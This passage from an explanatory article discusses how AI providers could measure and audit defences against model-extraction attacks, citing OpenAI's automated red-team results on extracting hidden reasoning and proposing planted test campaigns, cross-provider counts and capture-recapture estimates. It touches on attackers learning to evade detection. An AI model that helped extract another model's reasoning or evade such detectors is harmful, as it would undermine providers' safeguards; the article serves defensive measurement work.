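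In November, OpenAI said it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable. A rise in such a count could mean more attacks or better detection, and a fall could mean that attackers have given up or learned to avoid detection.

OpenAI's test results avoid that ambiguity because the testers knew about every attempt. The success rate for extracting reasoning fell from 54.0% to 0.2% when the reasoning came from an earlier request, and from 22.9% to 0.9% when it came from the current one. An attacker will use whichever works better, so the relevant drop is from 54.0% to 0.9%. If these are rates per try and the tries are independent, each success used to take about 2 tries and now takes about 111. But the attackers were OpenAI's own automated testers, and the new safeguards came with newer models, so some of the gain may be due to the models. Such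 a test shows how much harder extraction has become for a known attacker, but not how many real attackers there are or how hard they try.

### Data for an independent measurement

KultureGeek points out that Anthropic measured its own results and that they have not yet been independently audited. An audit would need data that providers don't currently publish.

A good before-and-after comparison would state the dates of both periods, the unit counted, and the rule for deciding that a request was extraction. Weekly figures from many months before deployment would show whether the baseline was unusually high. If the detector changed, the provider could run the new one over its old logs and the old one over new traffic, so that each covers both periods. This would remove the effect of switching detectors, but not the effect of attackers learning to hide.

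Planted test campaigns can measure how well attackers hide from detection. Outside testers, authorised by the provider but unknown to the staff who look for attackers, run extraction campaigns of known size. Suppose staff catch 12 out of 20 planted campaigns before the change and 6 out of 20 after it, and the provider reports a fall of 95%. The detected share has halved, so the formula gives a true fall of 90%. With so few campaigns, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 95%, which still rules out both a control with no effect and a 99% fall. If the testers are clumsier than the real attackers, staff will catch too many of them and the provider will overestimate the share of real attacks it detects, so the testers should keep adapting their methods to match those of real attackers.

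The same testers could train student models on the tokens they collect, then measure how capable those models become instead of only counting tokens. They could also run honest accounts with heavy or unusual workloads to measure the false-positive rate on accounts known to be innocent.

Measuring displacement requires counts from several providers, made with the same definitions and over the same weeks. Providers already share some information about attackers. In February, Anthropic said that industry partners had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms, and the agencies want model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to correlate what they see. So far, participants have used this sharing to catch attackers. If they also pooled their weekly totals, an auditor could check whether extraction rose elsewhere when one provider tightened its controls.

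Two independent sets of records can also be used to estimate the total number of attacking accounts, including those missing from both. Suppose a provider and a cloud platform separately examine the same accounts. The provider identifies 400 extraction accounts, the platform identifies 300, and 240 appear on both lists. The provider found 240 of the platform's 300, or 80%, so its 400 are probably about 80% of the total, which would be about 500. This method, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, assumes that being on one list does not make an account more likely to be on the other. Both companies will miss accounts that imitate ordinary customers well, so the estimate is probably too low.

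Finally, outsiders would need access to the provider's records, including traffic that nobody flagged. An auditor could examine a random sample of unflagged accounts. If 3,000 of them showed no extraction, the rule of three would put the share of attackers among unflagged accounts at no more than 0.1%. For a provider with ten million accounts, that still allows up to 10,000 attacker accounts, about as many as some disclosed campaigns used. The auditor would do better to sample most heavily where attackers are likely, such as among accounts that share payment details or arrive through proxies, and weight the results to correct for this. Because auditors would read customers' conversations, the provider would first have to settle what they may see and keep.
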